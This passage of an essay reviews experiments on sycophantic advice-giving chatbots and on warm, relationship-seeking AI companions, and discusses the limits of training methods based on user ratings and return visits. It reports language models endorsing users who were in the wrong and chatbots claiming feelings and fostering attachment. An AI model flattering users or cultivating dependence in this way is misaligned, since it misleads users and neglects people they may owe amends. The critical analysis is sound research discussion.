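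Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested eleven language models on requests for advice. The models endorsed the user's actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Some requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time.

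They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who had the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers better, trusted it more and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again. The effects on people's judgement of the quarrel were larger in the two experiments with invented disputes.

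The experiment compared an agreeing chatbot with a disapproving one. It had no neutral chatbot because, Cheng and colleagues explain, participants often took neutral answers as agreement. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more apologetic. The real quarrels were also ambiguous, so some participants who became more sure of themselves may have been right.

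The ratings of flattering advice are harder to correct than those of the televisions. The shoppers changed their verdict when they learned that the television lacked 8K resolution, but a user whose quarrel is never mended may not learn that a better answer would have mended it. Participants often mistakenly described the flattering chatbot as fair or objective, and they would not necessarily have discovered the mistake later.

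### A month with an AI companion

A single conversation can't show how liking changes with repetition. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the internal activity of a language model to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and assigned each participant to one of five versions. The most relationship-seeking version was warm, told jokes and claimed to have feelings, while the least was cold and formal.

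After each conversation, participants rated how engaging the chatbot was on a scale from 0 to 100. The warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed at any stage. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, which developers typically use in training, overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot in the long run.

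In this trial, people's first impressions correctly predicted which chatbot they would find more engaging after a month, but overstated the difference almost threefold. This matters when a developer has to trade warmth against something else. If accurate answers are worth 6 points to users, and warmth is worth 11 in the first week but 4 in the fourth, a developer who tests only in the first week would choose warmth even though users would value accuracy more by the fourth.

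Meanwhile, people became more attached. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Their sadness averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose over the month with all versions, but faster with the warm ones. People also felt less and less understood by the chatbot. After four weeks, the researchers found no discernible benefit to participants' psychological and social health.

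Kirk and colleagues interpret these results through Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking. People who used the warm chatbots came to like them less but became more inclined to seek out AI companionship. This interpretation is plausible, but two features of the data weaken it. About half of the fall in the warm chatbots' lead came from people coming to like the cold ones more, by 0.19 points per session. Ratings of the warm ones fell by 0.17 points per session, or only about 3 points in a month, which is much smaller than an addict's loss of pleasure in a drug.

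The main measure of attachment, sadness at the end of a conversation, is also an odd measure of wanting. Sadness is an unpleasant feeling, so it belongs to experienced utility, and someone may be sad to lose a friend without feeling any compulsion to see him. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. The intention to use AI companions in future is closer to what Berridge means by wanting, though it is still a statement and not a choice.

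A developer with only usage data could not distinguish a companion people enjoy from one they find hard to give up, because both would produce frequent visits. The daily ratings of liking help a little to distinguish them, and the weekly reports of sadness and understanding help more.

### What the remedies assume

Evans and colleagues model people's mistakes to infer what a person would choose without them. Somebody first has to decide what counts as a mistake, which is fairly easy when a person falsely believes a restaurant is open, but harder when a lonely man talks to a warm chatbot every night. The program will steer him towards a cooler companion if the programmer treats his attachment as a bias, and give him more of the same if she treats it as a preference. His visits to the chatbot don't show which treatment is correct.

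Asking people for ratings later helps when they have learned something new in the meantime. A customer can judge a shop's advice better once she knows what she bought. But when people rate an experience, the delay may only distort their memory of it. If a machine controlled colonoscopies and learned from ratings given the next day, it would learn that an extra minute of milder discomfort at the end raises the ratings, and it would prolong every examination. Training on later ratings optimizes for remembered utility, which is sensible for advice about televisions but questionable for pain.

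A system that learned from later ratings would also have to wait for them. Liang and colleagues avoid the delay by simulating the outcome, which is easy for a television with a list of features but much harder for advice about a marriage.

The third remedy combines choices with reports. Milli and colleagues describe an earlier method that tries to predict what people say they want. It uses clicks and viewing time as evidence only as far as they agree with those statements and help to predict them. Few users answer surveys, so a platform has to extrapolate from those who do to everyone else, and its predictions may mostly reflect people who like surveys.

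Another method in this family treats a person's return to a platform as a sign that they valued their last visit. Returning is more deliberate than lingering on a post, but it still measures decision utility. Participants in the flattery experiments were more inclined to return to the chatbot that made them less willing to apologise, and people also return because of cravings. Return visits are therefore most reliable as evidence of value when people also report, during the visits, that they find them pleasant or useful.

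Users' reports of how they feel while using an AI companion could correct errors in their memories and forecasts, and a developer could train the companion on those reports. This would make experienced utility the target, and a common objection is that people want more from their lives than pleasant moments. A flattering chatbot would also score highly, because people enjoy hearing agreement.

All these remedies concern the good of the person who gives the feedback. In many of the quarrels that participants described to the chatbots, someone else may have been owed an apology, and even a perfect measure of the user's utility would not include that person's good.
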